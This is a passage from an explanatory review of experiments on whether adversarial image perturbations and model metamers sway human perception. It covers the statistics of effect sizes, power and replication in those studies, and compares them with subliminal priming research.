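Because the search looked for images on which two networks disagree, people's agreement with the networks, averaged over all four, had to be about 50%, the chance level. Each answer matches exactly one of the two networks, so if people agree with the first on 70% of a pair's images, they agree with the second on 30%. Agreement with any single network could still have differed from chance.

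One network could still have matched people's answers much better than the others. Reznik and colleagues simulated participants who answered as one network would, with enough random variation to be only as consistent as real people. That network matched the simulated answers on 85.5–87.9% of trials, even on images aimed at it. With an average of 50% over four networks, the other three would average about 38%. In the real data, people's answers split no more unevenly than 57.9% to 42.1% between any two networks, and no split differed significantly from an even one.

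The result therefore shows that none of the four networks was much closer to people than the others. The ease of the search is evidence that all four were some distance from people. Eight attempts per combination produced 991 of the 1,008 images, and people mostly agreed about what those images showed. If two networks had shared people's boundaries, the search should have found few images on which those networks disagreed while people agreed.

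The 17 additional networks provide a fairer comparison, because the team did not use them to make or select images. These networks still agreed with individual participants 14 percentage points less often than participants agreed with one another (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). Their agreement with participants exceeded the 50% expected by chance by a little over half as much as participants' agreement with one another did. Networks that resisted attacks better did not agree with people significantly more often.

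Even this comparison somewhat favours people, because the team selected images on which two robust networks disagreed, without selecting for disagreement between people. Such images may be difficult for robust networks in general, so the 67.3% does not estimate how often robust networks agree with people on a typical picture.

The study also tested only networks trained with an L∞ limit. Gaziv and colleagues changed people's answers using networks trained with L2 limits. In the digit experiment by Golan and colleagues, the network trained with an L2 limit predicted people's ratings better than the one trained with an L∞ limit. A robust network of the kind whose adversarial images transfer best to people might therefore do better on controversial images, a possibility that Reznik and colleagues leave open.

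### How transfer and disagreement can coexist

Gaziv and colleagues could often steer people's answers with a robust network. Reznik and colleagues found only chance agreement between networks and people, but they argue that the two findings are compatible because transfer requires only a partial correspondence between a network and a person.

A model with two kinds of feature makes the argument more precise. Let h be the evidence in an image for "lion" over "race car" according to people, with a positive value meaning "lion". Suppose that two networks give the image the scores

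s₁ = h + e₁ and s₂ = h + e₂

where e₁ and e₂ come from features that only the first or only the second network uses. An ordinary attack on the first network raises s₁. Its gradient covers both kinds of feature, so the attack raises h as well as e₁, and people shift toward "lion". This is transfer.

A search for a controversial image instead needs a positive s₁ and a negative s₂. The difference between them is

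s₁ − s₂ = e₁ − e₂

and h cancels out. If both networks have private features that are equally easy to change, the cheapest solution is to raise e₁, lower e₂ and leave h alone. People's answers then depend on whatever value of h the image happens to have, and they match each network about half the time. But if the first network had no private features, so that e₁ was always zero, the search could make it answer "lion" only by raising h. People would then agree with it, as the simulated participants did.

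Transfer therefore shows that h contributes to a network's score, but boundaries coincide only if the private part is too small to change the answer. Chance-level agreement on controversial images shows that the private parts matter, but h may still be present. Agreement of 65–72% on images aimed at other networks suggests that it is, because the search did not manipulate the private features of the network under test.

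Unlike the networks in this model, the real networks probably share some features that people do not use, perhaps because they learned from the same photographs. The 17 networks agreed with one another 67.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as they agreed with people. If their private features were unrelated, two networks should agree less often than a network and a person, because two sets of private features would interfere instead of one.

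Boundaries can also differ on images that nobody optimised to cause disagreement. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, used an image generator to make 300 pictures that changed gradually from a duck to a rabbit. The generator worked from a mixture of the text descriptions "a duck" and "a rabbit", with α as the share of "a rabbit". For people and for eight standard networks, the researchers fitted the curve

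P(rabbit | α) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α − α₀)))

where α₀ is the mixture at which both answers are equally likely and β is the steepness of the change. The networks generally switched to "rabbit" at a lower α than people did, and their answers changed more abruptly.

A second series, from elephant to rabbit, showed a smaller difference in the same general direction. The networks' boundary may partly reflect the scoring. The researchers summed the probabilities of several ImageNet categories for each animal, which could favour an animal with more categories. They also did not test robust networks. Still, their method can locate a boundary without choosing images that favour or penalise any network.

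### Model metamers

A network can also ignore changes that people consider decisive. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, using images that a network processes almost exactly as it processes a given photograph. They call these images model metamers, after metamers, which are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour.

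To make a metamer, the team recorded a network's internal activity at one stage of processing as it received a photograph. They then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels to reduce the difference

‖F_k(x′) − F_k(x)‖

where x is the photograph, x′ the new image and F_k the activity at stage k. Later stages receive only the output of stage k, so a close match there also gives a close match at every later stage, and the network labels both images the same. The team discarded attempts that did not meet strict criteria for a match.

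Participants saw each image briefly, followed by a mask, and chose among 16 categories. Metamers from the early stages of standard networks still resembled the photographs, and participants recognised them. Recognition declined at later stages and fell close to chance (about 6%) at the last ones, where many of the metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified these images as accurately as the photographs.

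The same thing happened with networks trained without category labels, networks trained to rely less on texture, and some of the networks that best predicted recordings from the visual cortex. At the time of the experiment, four of the first five networks tested ranked in the top eleven on a standard benchmark for such predictions. A network can therefore predict neural responses to ordinary pictures well and still treat static as equivalent to a photograph of an object.

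Adversarial training made metamers considerably easier for people to recognise. The improvement over standard networks was significant for all five adversarially trained vision networks in the main test, whereas training with random noise of the same size had no such benefit. But people still recognised late-stage metamers from these five networks less often than natural images. Those recognition rates may also overstate how similar the networks are to people, because people can pick the right answer from 16 options even when an image is severely distorted.

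Greater robustness did not reliably make metamers even more recognisable. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between the two was 0.31 and not significant (p = 0.099). Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust, and people recognised one version's metamers much more often than the other's.

Robustness and recognisable metamers are separate requirements. A network is robust around a photograph of a dog if it gives the label "dog" to every image that people can't distinguish from the photograph. Its metamers, the images it treats as equivalent to the photograph, are recognisable if they all look like a dog to people. A network that meets the first requirement may fail the second by also labelling static as "dog". Conversely, a system that copied its input unchanged would meet the second requirement, since a photograph's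 only metamer would be the photograph itself, but it couldn't recognise anything.

Much of the mismatch was specific to individual networks. When people failed to recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually failed as well. Adversarial training made the metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise. In terms of the model above, adversarial training seems to reduce a network's private features without eliminating them.

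People may have private features too, but the test cannot reveal them because nobody can compute metamers for an individual brain. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and design greatly reduced the problem in networks, so private features are not an unavoidable part of recognition. This is a reason to expect better networks, but it does not show that people lack private features.

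*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* describes a related failure, in which a large perturbation destroys a picture but a network's answer stays the same. The attack moves the image at least a minimum distance from the original and keeps adjusting it to preserve the network's correct label. On small colour photographs with an L2 change of 16, or a root-mean-square change of about 74 levels, the attacked network remained 100% accurate and highly confident, while a second network's accuracy fell to 48.5%. Adversarial training did not prevent the attack. The only direct evidence about people is a pilot with five participants, so the metamer experiments are much stronger evidence that people fail to recognise images that a network classifies confidently.

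### How many images belong to a category

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that all such failures have a common geometric cause. They claim that a network confidently assigns vastly more images to a category than people would.

To study these images, they started from random noise and followed a network's gradient until it gave the chosen category a probability above 90%. They repeated this many times and measured how widely the resulting images varied, using the participation ratio

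d = (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

where each λⱼ is the variance of the images along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If the images differ along only one direction, d is 1. If they vary equally along all D directions, d is D.

Photographs of a single category, such as cats, had a participation ratio of about 10 in a collection of small colour images with 3,072 values each. The images that a standard network confidently labelled as that category had a ratio of about 3,060. For larger ImageNet images with 150,528 values each, the ratios were about 20 for the photographs and more than 130,000 for the images the network labelled.

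The word "exponential" refers to the way that volume grows with dimension. If an image could take ten distinguishable values along each direction, 10 directions would allow 10¹⁰ images, while 3,060 would allow 10³⁰⁶⁰. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region this large passes close to every possible image, which would explain why a small perturbation can reach any category. In a simplified version where the region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, the squared distance to it from a random image includes the term

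(D − d) / 6

since two random values between 0 and 1 differ by an average square of 1/6, and every dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds one such difference. A larger d therefore means a shorter distance.

The theory predicts that more robust networks have smaller regions, and Salvatore and colleagues confirmed this across 18 networks. The participation ratio fell to about 250 for the most robust networks, still about 25 times the ratio for photographs. In one of these networks, some images from the categories with the lowest ratios (80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses) were recognisable as animals. Most of the other images looked like noise.

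The numbers make the comparison with people look more direct than it is, because Salvatore and colleagues used photographs as a stand-in for the images people would call a cat, instead of asking people. People also recognise cats in drawings, silhouettes and noisy pictures, so the human category includes more than photographs.

The sampling method also affects the result. Random noise varies almost equally in every direction, and a standard network needs only a small change to label it "cat", so the final images remain nearly as varied as the original noise. The high participation ratio therefore partly measures how little the search had to change the noise. The ratio also isn't strictly a measure of dimension. For both people and networks, a confidently classified image keeps its label after a small enough change in any direction, so both categories technically extend in all 3,072 directions.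 Strong evidence shows that standard networks confidently label a great deal of static as cats, but the claim that their category is exponentially larger than people's depends on treating photographs as the whole human category and the participation ratio as a measure of volume.

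## Effect sizes, statistical power and replication

Reported effects of adversarial images on people range from about 2 percentage points to 50 or more. The largest are obvious without statistics, but the smallest appear only in averages over hundreds of people. The credibility of these small effects therefore depends on how the researchers sampled people and images, and on whether other groups have replicated them.

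### The main results side by side

Every row of the table except the last shows an effect as a difference from a baseline, which is either the rate expected from guessing or the rate on control images. The last row shows a total rate.

| Study and task | Perturbation size | Viewing time | Participants | Baseline | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues, two labels, one correct | ε = 32 | 63 or 71 ms, masked | 38 | Errors on flipped images | 4 to 9 more errors |
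| Elsayed and colleagues, two wrong labels | ε = 40 | 63 or 71 ms, masked | 38 | 50% | Above chance, no figure published |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, cat or dog | ε = 32 | Unlimited | 50 | 8.9% errors on flipped images | 4.6 more errors |
| Same study, Experiment 2 | ε = 2 to 16 | Unlimited | 389 | 50% | 3 to 5 |
| Same study, Experiment 3 | ε = 2 to 16 | Unlimited | 396 | 50% | 5 to 7 |
| Same study, Experiment 4 | ε = 2 to 16 | Unlimited | 389 | 50% | 5 to 7 |
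| Same study, Experiment 4, smallest ε only | ε = 2 | Unlimited | 389 | 50% | 2 |
| Yuan and colleagues, human or monkey face, standard ensemble | Root-mean-square change of 28 levels | 1 second or more | 4 or 5 per image | Control images | No clear effect |
| Same study, model of the monkey brain | Root-mean-square change of 28 levels | 1 second or more | 4 or 5 per image | 14% for the best control | 50 |
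| Gaziv and colleagues, nine labels, standard network | L2 budget of 30 | 200 ms | 119 | Unaltered photographs | No targeted effect |
| Same study, robust network, targeted | L2 budget of 30 | 200 ms | 119 | 11% | 49 |
| Same study, robust network, untargeted | L2 budget of 30 | 200 ms | 119 | None | About 90% of answers no longer named the original animal |

Percentage points are not directly comparable across all rows because the largest possible effect depends on the task. Agreement in a two-way choice can rise at most 50 points above chance, while the rate of choosing one answer among nine can rise 89 points. As a share of the possible rise, the average bias in Experiment 4 is about 12%, the bias at ε = 2 is about 4%, and the targeted effect of the robust network is about 55%.

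Without a published effect size for the 2018 images with two wrong labels, later researchers cannot compare that effect with their own or include it in a pooled estimate.

### Why Cohen's d misleads across studies

Many papers summarise an effect with Cohen's d. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels can mislead here because d depends on the spread between participants. Much of that spread is chance variation, which depends on how many answers each person gave.

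Suppose that every participant has a true bias b and gives n answers. Guessing alone makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of about √(0.25/n). If people's true biases also differ, with a standard deviation of τ, then

d = b / √(τ² + 0.25/n)

In the 2023 paired-image experiments, each person gave 96 scored answers, or 24 for each value of ε if the answers were spread evenly. The next table shows the expected results if everyone had the same true bias of 2 percentage points (τ = 0).

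| Answers per person | Spread from guessing (percentage points) | Cohen's d for a bias of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 10.2 | 0.20 |
| 48 | 7.2 | 0.28 |
| 96 | 5.1 | 0.39 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 0.80 |

The first row nearly matches the values Veerabadran and colleagues report at ε = 2, which are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.18 for the three experiments. With 400 answers per person, the same bias would count as a large effect, even though the images would influence people no more strongly.

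In a real example from the same paper, the team repeated Experiment 4 with convolutional networks and found a bias of only 1.5 points, yet d was again 0.2. This is probably because the 96 answers covered two types of network, giving 48 for each instead of 24.

Researchers also calculate d in different ways. For the 2018 brief-exposure data, Veerabadran and colleagues report t = 4.46 and d = 0.66 for the difference in errors between adversarial and flipped images. This d matches the formula for two separate groups, t × √(2/91), where 91 is the number of results in the analysis. But the same people saw both kinds of image, and the usual formula for paired measurements, t/√91, gives 0.47. The reported d of 0.45 for the untimed cat and dog task follows the paired formula. When both use that formula, brief exposure and unlimited viewing have almost the same effect size (0.47 and 0.45), although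 the reported values make the effect of brief exposure look much larger.

### How much people differ

The published statistics also allow an estimate of how much participants truly differed. In Experiment 4, the bias averaged over all values of ε was about 6 points, and the reported test (F = 126.7) implies a standard deviation of about 10.5 points between people. Random guessing, with 96 answers per person, would produce a standard deviation of only 5.1 points. Removing that contribution leaves a standard deviation of √(10.5² − 5.1²), or about 9 points, from real differences between participants.

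If true biases followed a normal distribution with those values, about a quarter of participants would have had no bias toward the target or a bias against it, and one in ten would have had a bias of more than 17 points. We can therefore infer little about a typical person from the 6-point average. The same calculation gives about 9 points of real variation for Experiment 3 and about 4 for Experiment 2.

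These estimates are rough because they rely on rounded averages, but the pattern is plausible. Most people would understand the question in Experiment 2 the same way, while the odder questions in the other two experiments left more room for different strategies.

### How many participants a small effect needs

The power of a study is the probability that it will find a significant result if the effect is real. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the required number of participants is approximately

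N = ((1.96 + 0.84) / d)²

For d = 0.18, this gives about 240 people. Experiment 4 had 389 participants, which gave it a power of about 94%, or 85% after correcting for the four values of ε tested. A repeat with only 100 people, roughly the number that judged each pair of classes in 2023, would have a power of about 44%, so it would fail more often than not even if the original result were correct.

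Collecting more answers per person can partly make up for having fewer participants. With 400 answers each, about 15 participants would be enough to detect a bias of 2 points if everyone had the same true bias. But if people differ as much as they seem to in Experiment 4, a group that small could easily have an unusual average bias.

Veerabadran and colleagues aimed for about 100 people per condition to make their samples comparable with those of similar earlier studies, and did not use a power analysis. This is not a serious problem for results that were clearly significant. There is also no sign in the group sizes, which ranged from 90 to 101, that the team kept adding people to one condition until it reached significance.

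Researchers planning a new study should still assume an effect smaller than d = 0.18, because published effects tend to be too large. A study that overestimates an effect by chance is more likely to reach significance and be published. If the true effect were d = 0.12, a replication with the same number of answers per person would need about 545 people.

### What counts as one observation

A significance test assumes independent observations, but answers from the same person are related. Someone with poor eyesight, for example, will make more errors throughout a session. A test that treats thousands of answers as independent will usually overstate the certainty of the result.

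The 2023 reanalysis of data from Elsayed and colleagues avoids the worst form of this problem by calculating one error rate per person, class pair and kind of image. But it still treats the results for different class pairs as independent, even though the 91 results (35, 24 and 32 for the three pairs) came from only 38 people.

The overlap probably does not explain the result. In the worst case, where each person's results for different class pairs are perfectly correlated and extra pairs add no information, t would fall from 4.46 to between 2.7 and 2.8. That is still significant with 38 people (two-sided p of about 0.01).

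All 38 participants came from the researchers' own institute, and the 2018 paper lists its lead author at Google Brain, a machine-learning laboratory, so some participants may have known what adversarial images look like. Online participants in the later untimed task showed a similar difference, which suggests that the extra errors do not depend on such knowledge.

### Why images are a sample too

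A claim that adversarial images influence people is about images in general, so the images in an experiment are a sample, just as the participants are. Suppose a perturbation happens to give one vase a pair of pointed ears. Testing a thousand people on that vase would show conclusively that they find it cat-like, but would provide almost no evidence about other vases.

The uncertainty in an average bias has three parts:

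variance = τ²/N + σ²/M + 0.25/A

N is the number of people, M the number of image pairs and A the total number of answers. As before, τ measures how much the true bias differs between people, and σ how much it differs between image pairs. Adding people reduces the first and third terms, but only adding image pairs reduces the second.

Variation between image pairs probably added little uncertainty in the 2023 experiments. Each experiment used 1,536 pairs, which would include 384 at ε = 2 if the team divided them evenly among the ε levels. If the true bias varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 5 points, allowing for this would lower the t value for ε = 2 in Experiment 4 from 3.45 to about 3.1, which would still be significant after correction. With only 20 image pairs, the same variation would add a standard error of 1.1 points, more than half the size of the effect.

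Veerabadran and colleagues did not report an analysis of this kind in the main article, but three of their checks bear on it.

- Their test for a normal distribution of biases across pairs would reveal a few pairs with enormous effects, but not a more even split. If half of the pairs had a bias of 12 points and the rest had none, the average would be 6. With about 24 answers per pair, chance variation would hide the two groups.
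- The bias disappeared when they shuffled the data, but every shuffled dataset still contains the same images, so this does not show what would happen with new ones.
- In the repeat of Experiment 4, they found that some images influenced separate groups of participants in the same way, and that images varied in how well they worked. This suggests that σ is greater than zero, and so that the choice of images matters.

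A common solution is to resample both people and images. Researchers draw a random set of participants from the study, allowing repeats, and do the same with the images. They then recalculate the average, and repeat all this thousands of times. The spread of the averages shows how much the result might change with new people and new images. Gaziv and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals this way, as did Reznik and colleagues for the 60 people and 1,008 images in their study of disagreement.

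The categories are also a sample. Every class or pair of classes in Experiments 2 to 4 gave a result above chance, which is encouraging, but there were too few to show how the bias would vary across the thousands of categories people can recognise.

### What other groups have repeated

No one has published a direct replication of the brief-exposure experiment. Experiment 1 in the 2023 article reuses the original data, according to the article's data statement, so it is not a replication. The 2018 paper's seven authors are all among the 2023 article's eleven.

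The evidence within that group is fairly consistent. The untimed cat and dog task, Experiments 2 to 4 and the repeat of Experiment 4 each used new participants and found effects in the predicted direction. The repeat, with about 380 people, also used images from different networks, so the original result did not depend on one set of perturbations. But the same team designed and analysed all these experiments, so any weakness in its methods could affect them all.

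Yuan and colleagues came closest to an independent test. They reproduced the 2018 method with an ensemble of standard networks, but used faces and gave people ample time to look. They describe the resulting images as "generally ineffective" on people. In the comparisons between faces, the correct category was always one of the two options, so the test did not repeat the 2018 condition in which both options were wrong.

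Their third comparison started from brown noise, which contains no real object, and asked people whether each image showed a face. People saw faces in about 15% of the ensemble's images at the lowest noise level. But at the highest level, they also saw faces in 18% of control images, whose perturbation was made by blending in a real face and was turned upside down. Because a control could produce a similar rate, the 15% is weak evidence of transfer. People readily see faces in random patterns, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that the question encouraged them to do so.

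The label-guessing experiments by Zhou and Firestone have received the most independent scrutiny. Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the public data and ran five new experiments. They confirmed above-chance agreement for some images, but found that it depended heavily on which images and wrong answers the researchers chose. Their results support a narrower version of the original finding. They do not bear directly on the paired-image results, because most of the pictures in the label-guessing work had no original object.

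No independent group appears to have published a direct replication of the paired-image experiments or of the nine-way naming task with robust networks. Veerabadran and colleagues put their participants' answers in a public repository, but no one else seems to have published a reanalysis. Their article's supplementary files contain only an appendix and a reporting summary, not the reviewers' reports.

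The articles on the 2018, 2023 and robust-network experiments also do not mention preregistration, the practice of publishing hypotheses and an analysis plan before collecting data. Without it, readers cannot tell which decisions the researchers made in advance. In the 2023 study, for example, the rule for failed attention checks was stricter in Experiments 2 and 3 than in Experiment 4. The researchers may have had a good reason for this difference, and the difference is unlikely to have created the bias. The networks also determined the predicted direction of every effect before anyone took part, so the researchers had less freedom than in a study where any difference would count as a discovery.

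### Why some experiments found no effect

Gaziv and colleagues found no targeted effect for standard networks at an L2 budget of 30, while Veerabadran and colleagues found a bias with much smaller perturbations. The difference in tasks alone could explain this apparent conflict, though the studies also differ in many other ways, including whether they used one network or an ensemble.

Suppose that each answer depends on the strength of the evidence for the target class, which varies randomly from trial to trial. In a balanced two-way choice, moving the evidence by 0.05 standard deviations raises agreement from 50% to 52%. In the nine-way task, the correct answer is available, so people should rarely name any particular wrong class. If they did so in 1.5% of answers, the threshold for naming it would lie 2.17 standard deviations above the average evidence. The same shift would move the threshold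 to 2.12 and raise the rate only to 1.7%:

1 − Φ(2.17) ≈ 0.015 and 1 − Φ(2.12) ≈ 0.017

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A bias of 2 points has shrunk to 0.2 points. To detect it with 80% power, a study would need about 60,000 answers in each condition. If each of the 119 participants completed one session, Gaziv and colleagues collected about 11,900 main answers for all of their conditions together. Even a shift large enough to produce a 6-point bias in a two-way choice would raise the naming rate by only about 0.7 points, and detecting it would take around 6,000 answers per condition.

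On these assumptions, the nine-way task could not have detected an effect of the size found in 2023. The model is a simplification, because comparing two images is a different task from naming one, and the starting rate of 1.5% is only an illustration. But whatever the exact numbers, a small influence has the most effect when the options are evenly balanced and very little when one is plainly right.

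The same reasoning applies to the face experiment. According to Yuan and colleagues, the 2018 exposures were so brief that people identified only about 65% of the unaltered images correctly. A shift in the evidence that lowers accuracy from 65% to 59% would lower it from 97% to only about 96%. Yuan and colleagues kept only participants who performed well on unaltered images, so a small influence probably could not have changed most answers. With 40 altered faces and four or five answers for each, a difference of about 1 point would be too small to distinguish from chance variation.

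Results from a single team support this explanation. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people made relatively few errors naming single adversarial images, even at ε = 16, although perturbations of the same size shifted their choices between paired images. Gaziv and colleagues describe their standard-network result as confirming earlier reports that people are "only very weakly sensitive" to such perturbations.

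The null results still put an upper limit on how strong the influence can be. Perturbations from the standard networks in these studies did not make people choose the target class over a clearly visible object at any substantial rate.

### What a decisive replication would need

An independent team could settle whether the small effects are real with a preregistered replication of Experiment 4. The replication would keep the paired images, the unlimited viewing time and the reversed question, since together they rule out most simple explanations. It would use new photographs and new perturbations at ε = 2 and ε = 16. Some of the class pairs should be similar, such as cat and dog, so that people could not succeed just by telling animal textures from straight edges. The instructions should not mention a machine.

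The sample should be large enough to detect a bias of 1 point at ε = 2, half of the reported value. Suppose that 400 people each gave 100 answers at this level, covering 1,000 image pairs between them. If true biases varied by 3 points between people and 5 points between pairs, the variance in squared percentage points would be

3²/400 + 5²/1,000 + 2,500/40,000 ≈ 0.11

The standard error would be 0.33 points and the power about 85%. With 50 image pairs, the power would fall to about 26%, even with the same number of people and answers. If there were no bias, the 95% confidence interval from the larger design would extend about 0.65 points on either side of the estimate, so it would almost certainly exclude the reported 2 points.

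The same participants should also name single images from a list of nine categories that includes the correct one. Some of these images should be perturbed using an ensemble of standard networks and others using a robust network, with the same root-mean-square change. If the explanation based on task sensitivity is right, the ensemble's perturbations will shift choices between paired images but barely change the names participants give, and the larger perturbations from the robust network will change both. If the ensemble's perturbations don't affect the paired choices either, the 2023 result at ε = 2 probably depended on something specific to the original images or procedure.

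## Comparison with subliminal priming

Priming is the influence of one stimulus on how a person responds to another, and it is subliminal when the person does not consciously perceive the first. Veerabadran and colleagues use the comparison with priming to explain why a bias of a few percentage points might matter outside the laboratory. They write that stimuli in the environment can affect people's thinking even when people can't say what affected them, and cite a 2016 article by the psychologist John Bargh. But the evidence for priming is much better for some effects than others, depending mainly on what researchers try to influence and how soon they measure it.

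### From a cinema stunt to masked words

In September 1957, the market researcher James Vicary announced that he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto a cinema screen in New Jersey every five seconds during a film. He claimed that this had raised popcorn sales by 58% and soda sales by 18% over six weeks. According to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, the UK and Australia soon banned subliminal advertising, but every attempt to replicate the result failed. Five years later, Vicary called the experiment "a gimmick". Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* cites a 1962 interview in which he admitted that he had collected too little data to mean anything. Accounts differ on how long each message lasted. Scientific American gives three milliseconds, while Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes* gives 1/3000 of a second, a ninth as long.

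A 1991 experiment by Anthony Greenwald and colleagues tested self-help cassettes that hid spoken messages in classical music. For five weeks, 237 people listened daily to a cassette meant to improve either memory or self-confidence. Half of the cassettes carried the wrong label. The messages improved neither memory nor self-confidence, but participants believed that they had improved in whichever one the label named.

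Psychologists have studied whether people can process the meaning of a word they cannot see. In 1983, Anthony Marcel reported that they can. He showed people a word so briefly before a mask that they could barely tell whether any word had appeared, yet it still helped them recognise a related word shown next. Daniel Holender reviewed this and similar work in 1986 and argued that the experiments had not established that people were unable to identify the words during the priming trials. Researchers had often tested visibility separately, with few trials and under somewhat different viewing conditions.

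Greenwald, Draine and Abrams obtained more reliable results in 1996 by making people classify a visible word within a narrow time window. A masked word influenced their answers, but only if the visible word followed within about 100 milliseconds. The masked word had no detectable effect on the next trial, so its influence fades too quickly to affect a later purchase.

### Quick responses and later behaviour

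Many experiments have since confirmed that masked stimuli affect quick responses. In *Long-Term Semantic Memory Versus Contextual Memory in Unconscious Number Processing*, Greenwald, Abrams and colleagues asked people whether visible two-digit numbers were larger or smaller than 55. Responses depended on whether a masked number shown first fell on the same side of 55 as the visible one. The effect occurred even with masked numbers that participants never had to classify, so they could not have learned to link those numbers with a button. Ansorge, Kunde and Kiefer (2014) conclude in a review that masked stimuli can trigger responses, semantic processing and shifts of attention, but that people need conscious vision to set up a new task.

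The evidence that priming affects later behaviour is much weaker. In a 1996 experiment by Bargh and colleagues, students rearranged scrambled sentences, some of which contained words associated with old age. Students who had read these words then walked more slowly down a corridor. The words were in plain view, but the students were supposedly unaware of their influence. When Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with 120 people and automatic timing, the words had no effect on walking speed. In a second experiment, with 50 people, participants slowed down only when the experimenters expected them to.

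The 2016 article that Veerabadran and colleagues cite is also about the difference between noticing a stimulus and noticing its influence. Their comparison therefore relies on the part of the field with the most replication problems. Some studies with masked stimuli have these problems too. Tal and Mudrik (2024) note that researchers have revisited several findings about complex unconscious processing after failures to replicate.

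Research on drink choices falls between these two kinds of priming. In 2006, Karremans, Stroebe and Claus repeatedly flashed "Lipton Ice", a brand of iced tea, for 23 milliseconds during a computer task. The control group saw nonsense syllables. Participants then chose between Lipton Ice and mineral water. In a second experiment, the researchers gave some participants salty drops to make them thirsty.

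| Participants | Chose Lipton Ice after seeing its name | Chose Lipton Ice without seeing its name |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | More than 80% | 30% |
| Not thirsty | About 50% | 20% |

These figures come from a Scientific American article by one of the researchers, who writes that the flashes influenced only thirsty people. But the gap for people who were not thirsty is about 30 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with that statement unless the groups were very small. A 2011 follow-up by some of the same researchers narrowed the claim further, to thirsty people who liked the drink but did not have it regularly.

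A separate team reported a similar pattern in 2009. They flashed the logos of invented brands of dextrose pills, and the more tired participants were, the more they preferred the brand they had been shown. This result supports the general idea but does not directly replicate the drink experiment. In both experiments, people chose during the session or just after it. The article concludes that subliminal advertising would have to reach people close to the moment of decision and fit what they already wanted.

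### The error in comparing two significance tests

Claims about unconscious processing usually rest on two tasks. In the direct task, participants try to identify a masked stimulus. In the indirect task, they respond to a visible stimulus, and researchers measure whether the masked one made them faster or slower. Researchers often conclude that people processed the masked stimulus unconsciously if the indirect effect is significant but performance in the direct task is not significantly above chance.

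*Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming* (Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues, 2020) shows why this does not follow. The direct task measures how well people classify individual stimuli, whereas the indirect task compares averages over thousands of responses. A difference between averages can be very clear even when each response contains almost no information.

They illustrate this with birth weights. Newborn boys weigh slightly more than girls on average, but the two ranges overlap so much that someone who knows only a baby's weight can guess its sex correctly just 55% of the time. This corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.25. Now suppose that the same person reports the weights of n girls and n boys, and a researcher compares the averages. The difference, in units of its standard error, is about

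t ≈ d′ / √(2/n)

For 3,000 babies of each sex, t is about 9.7, which is highly significant. The guesses and the reported weights contain exactly the same information, but by the usual reasoning, the person would have unconscious knowledge of the babies' sex that their guesses do not reveal.

Meyen and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated an influential 1998 experiment on masked numbers. Their 24 participants saw a number for 42 milliseconds between two masks, then a clearly visible number. In the direct task, they judged whether the masked number was larger or smaller than five and were right 54.9% of the time. In the indirect task, they judged the visible number and responded 12 milliseconds faster when both numbers were on the same side of five (p < 0.001).

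To compare the tasks on one scale, the researchers used each response time to guess whether the two numbers had been on the same side. They labelled responses faster than the participant's median as "same" and slower ones as "different". These guesses were also right 54.9% of the time. d′ was 0.26 for the direct task and 0.25 for the indirect one, so the response times held no more information about the masked numbers than the participants' own judgments.

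In the 1998 experiment, performance on the direct tasks was not significantly above chance, but only six or seven people did each task. When Meyen and colleagues kept only their first seven participants and 112 trials from each, their own result was no longer significant (p = 0.085), even though d′ was slightly higher, at 0.31. A small awareness test can therefore fail to show that a stimulus was visible.

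They also reanalysed 15 influential studies and found hardly any evidence that the indirect task was more sensitive. They had to estimate sensitivity from published summary statistics, but they chose assumptions that favoured the original claims. The 12-millisecond difference was real, so masked stimuli can affect response times, but such an effect does not by itself show that people know more than they can report.

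A recent experiment suggests that unconscious priming sometimes occurs. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach*, tested six people, each for more than 3,000 trials per task. An arrow appeared for 12.5 milliseconds, and after a delay a larger arrow masked it. At every delay except the shortest, all six responded faster when the arrows pointed the same way. Their ability to identify the first arrow varied much more. Three of them performed at chance at some delays where the first arrow still affected their response times, and a direct comparison of the two tasks confirmed the difference.

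Practice also affected performance. In the original 2003 version of this experiment, people given minimal instructions performed at chance at every delay. With thorough training, the six participants as a group did better than chance at every delay. The case for unconscious priming still depends on the assumption that the awareness task was at least as sensitive as the other task.

### Awareness in the adversarial experiments

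In their main article, Veerabadran and colleagues claim that perturbations influence people's judgments, but not that this happens unconsciously. They report no confidence ratings or awareness test there, so they do not make the statistical error that Meyen and colleagues describe, which involves setting a significant effect beside a failed awareness test. Elsayed and colleagues had even less reason to claim unconscious influence in 2018, since they deliberately made their perturbations large enough to notice.

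Elsayed and Mozer go further and link the 2023 results to research on influence without awareness. Participants reported feeling that they were choosing arbitrarily, but this is weak evidence of unconscious processing, because someone who is right 52% of the time and judges their own accuracy perfectly should feel that they are almost guessing.

The question in the paired-image experiments is also much closer to the direct task of a priming experiment than to the indirect one. A perturbation toward "cat" is meant to make an image more cat-like, and participants had to say which image was more cat-like. Priming researchers would treat above-chance answers as a sign that people could use the information deliberately. Averaged over all values of ε, people in Experiment 4 were right about as often as the people who judged the masked numbers, whose accuracy Meyen and colleagues counted as evidence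 against a purely unconscious effect.

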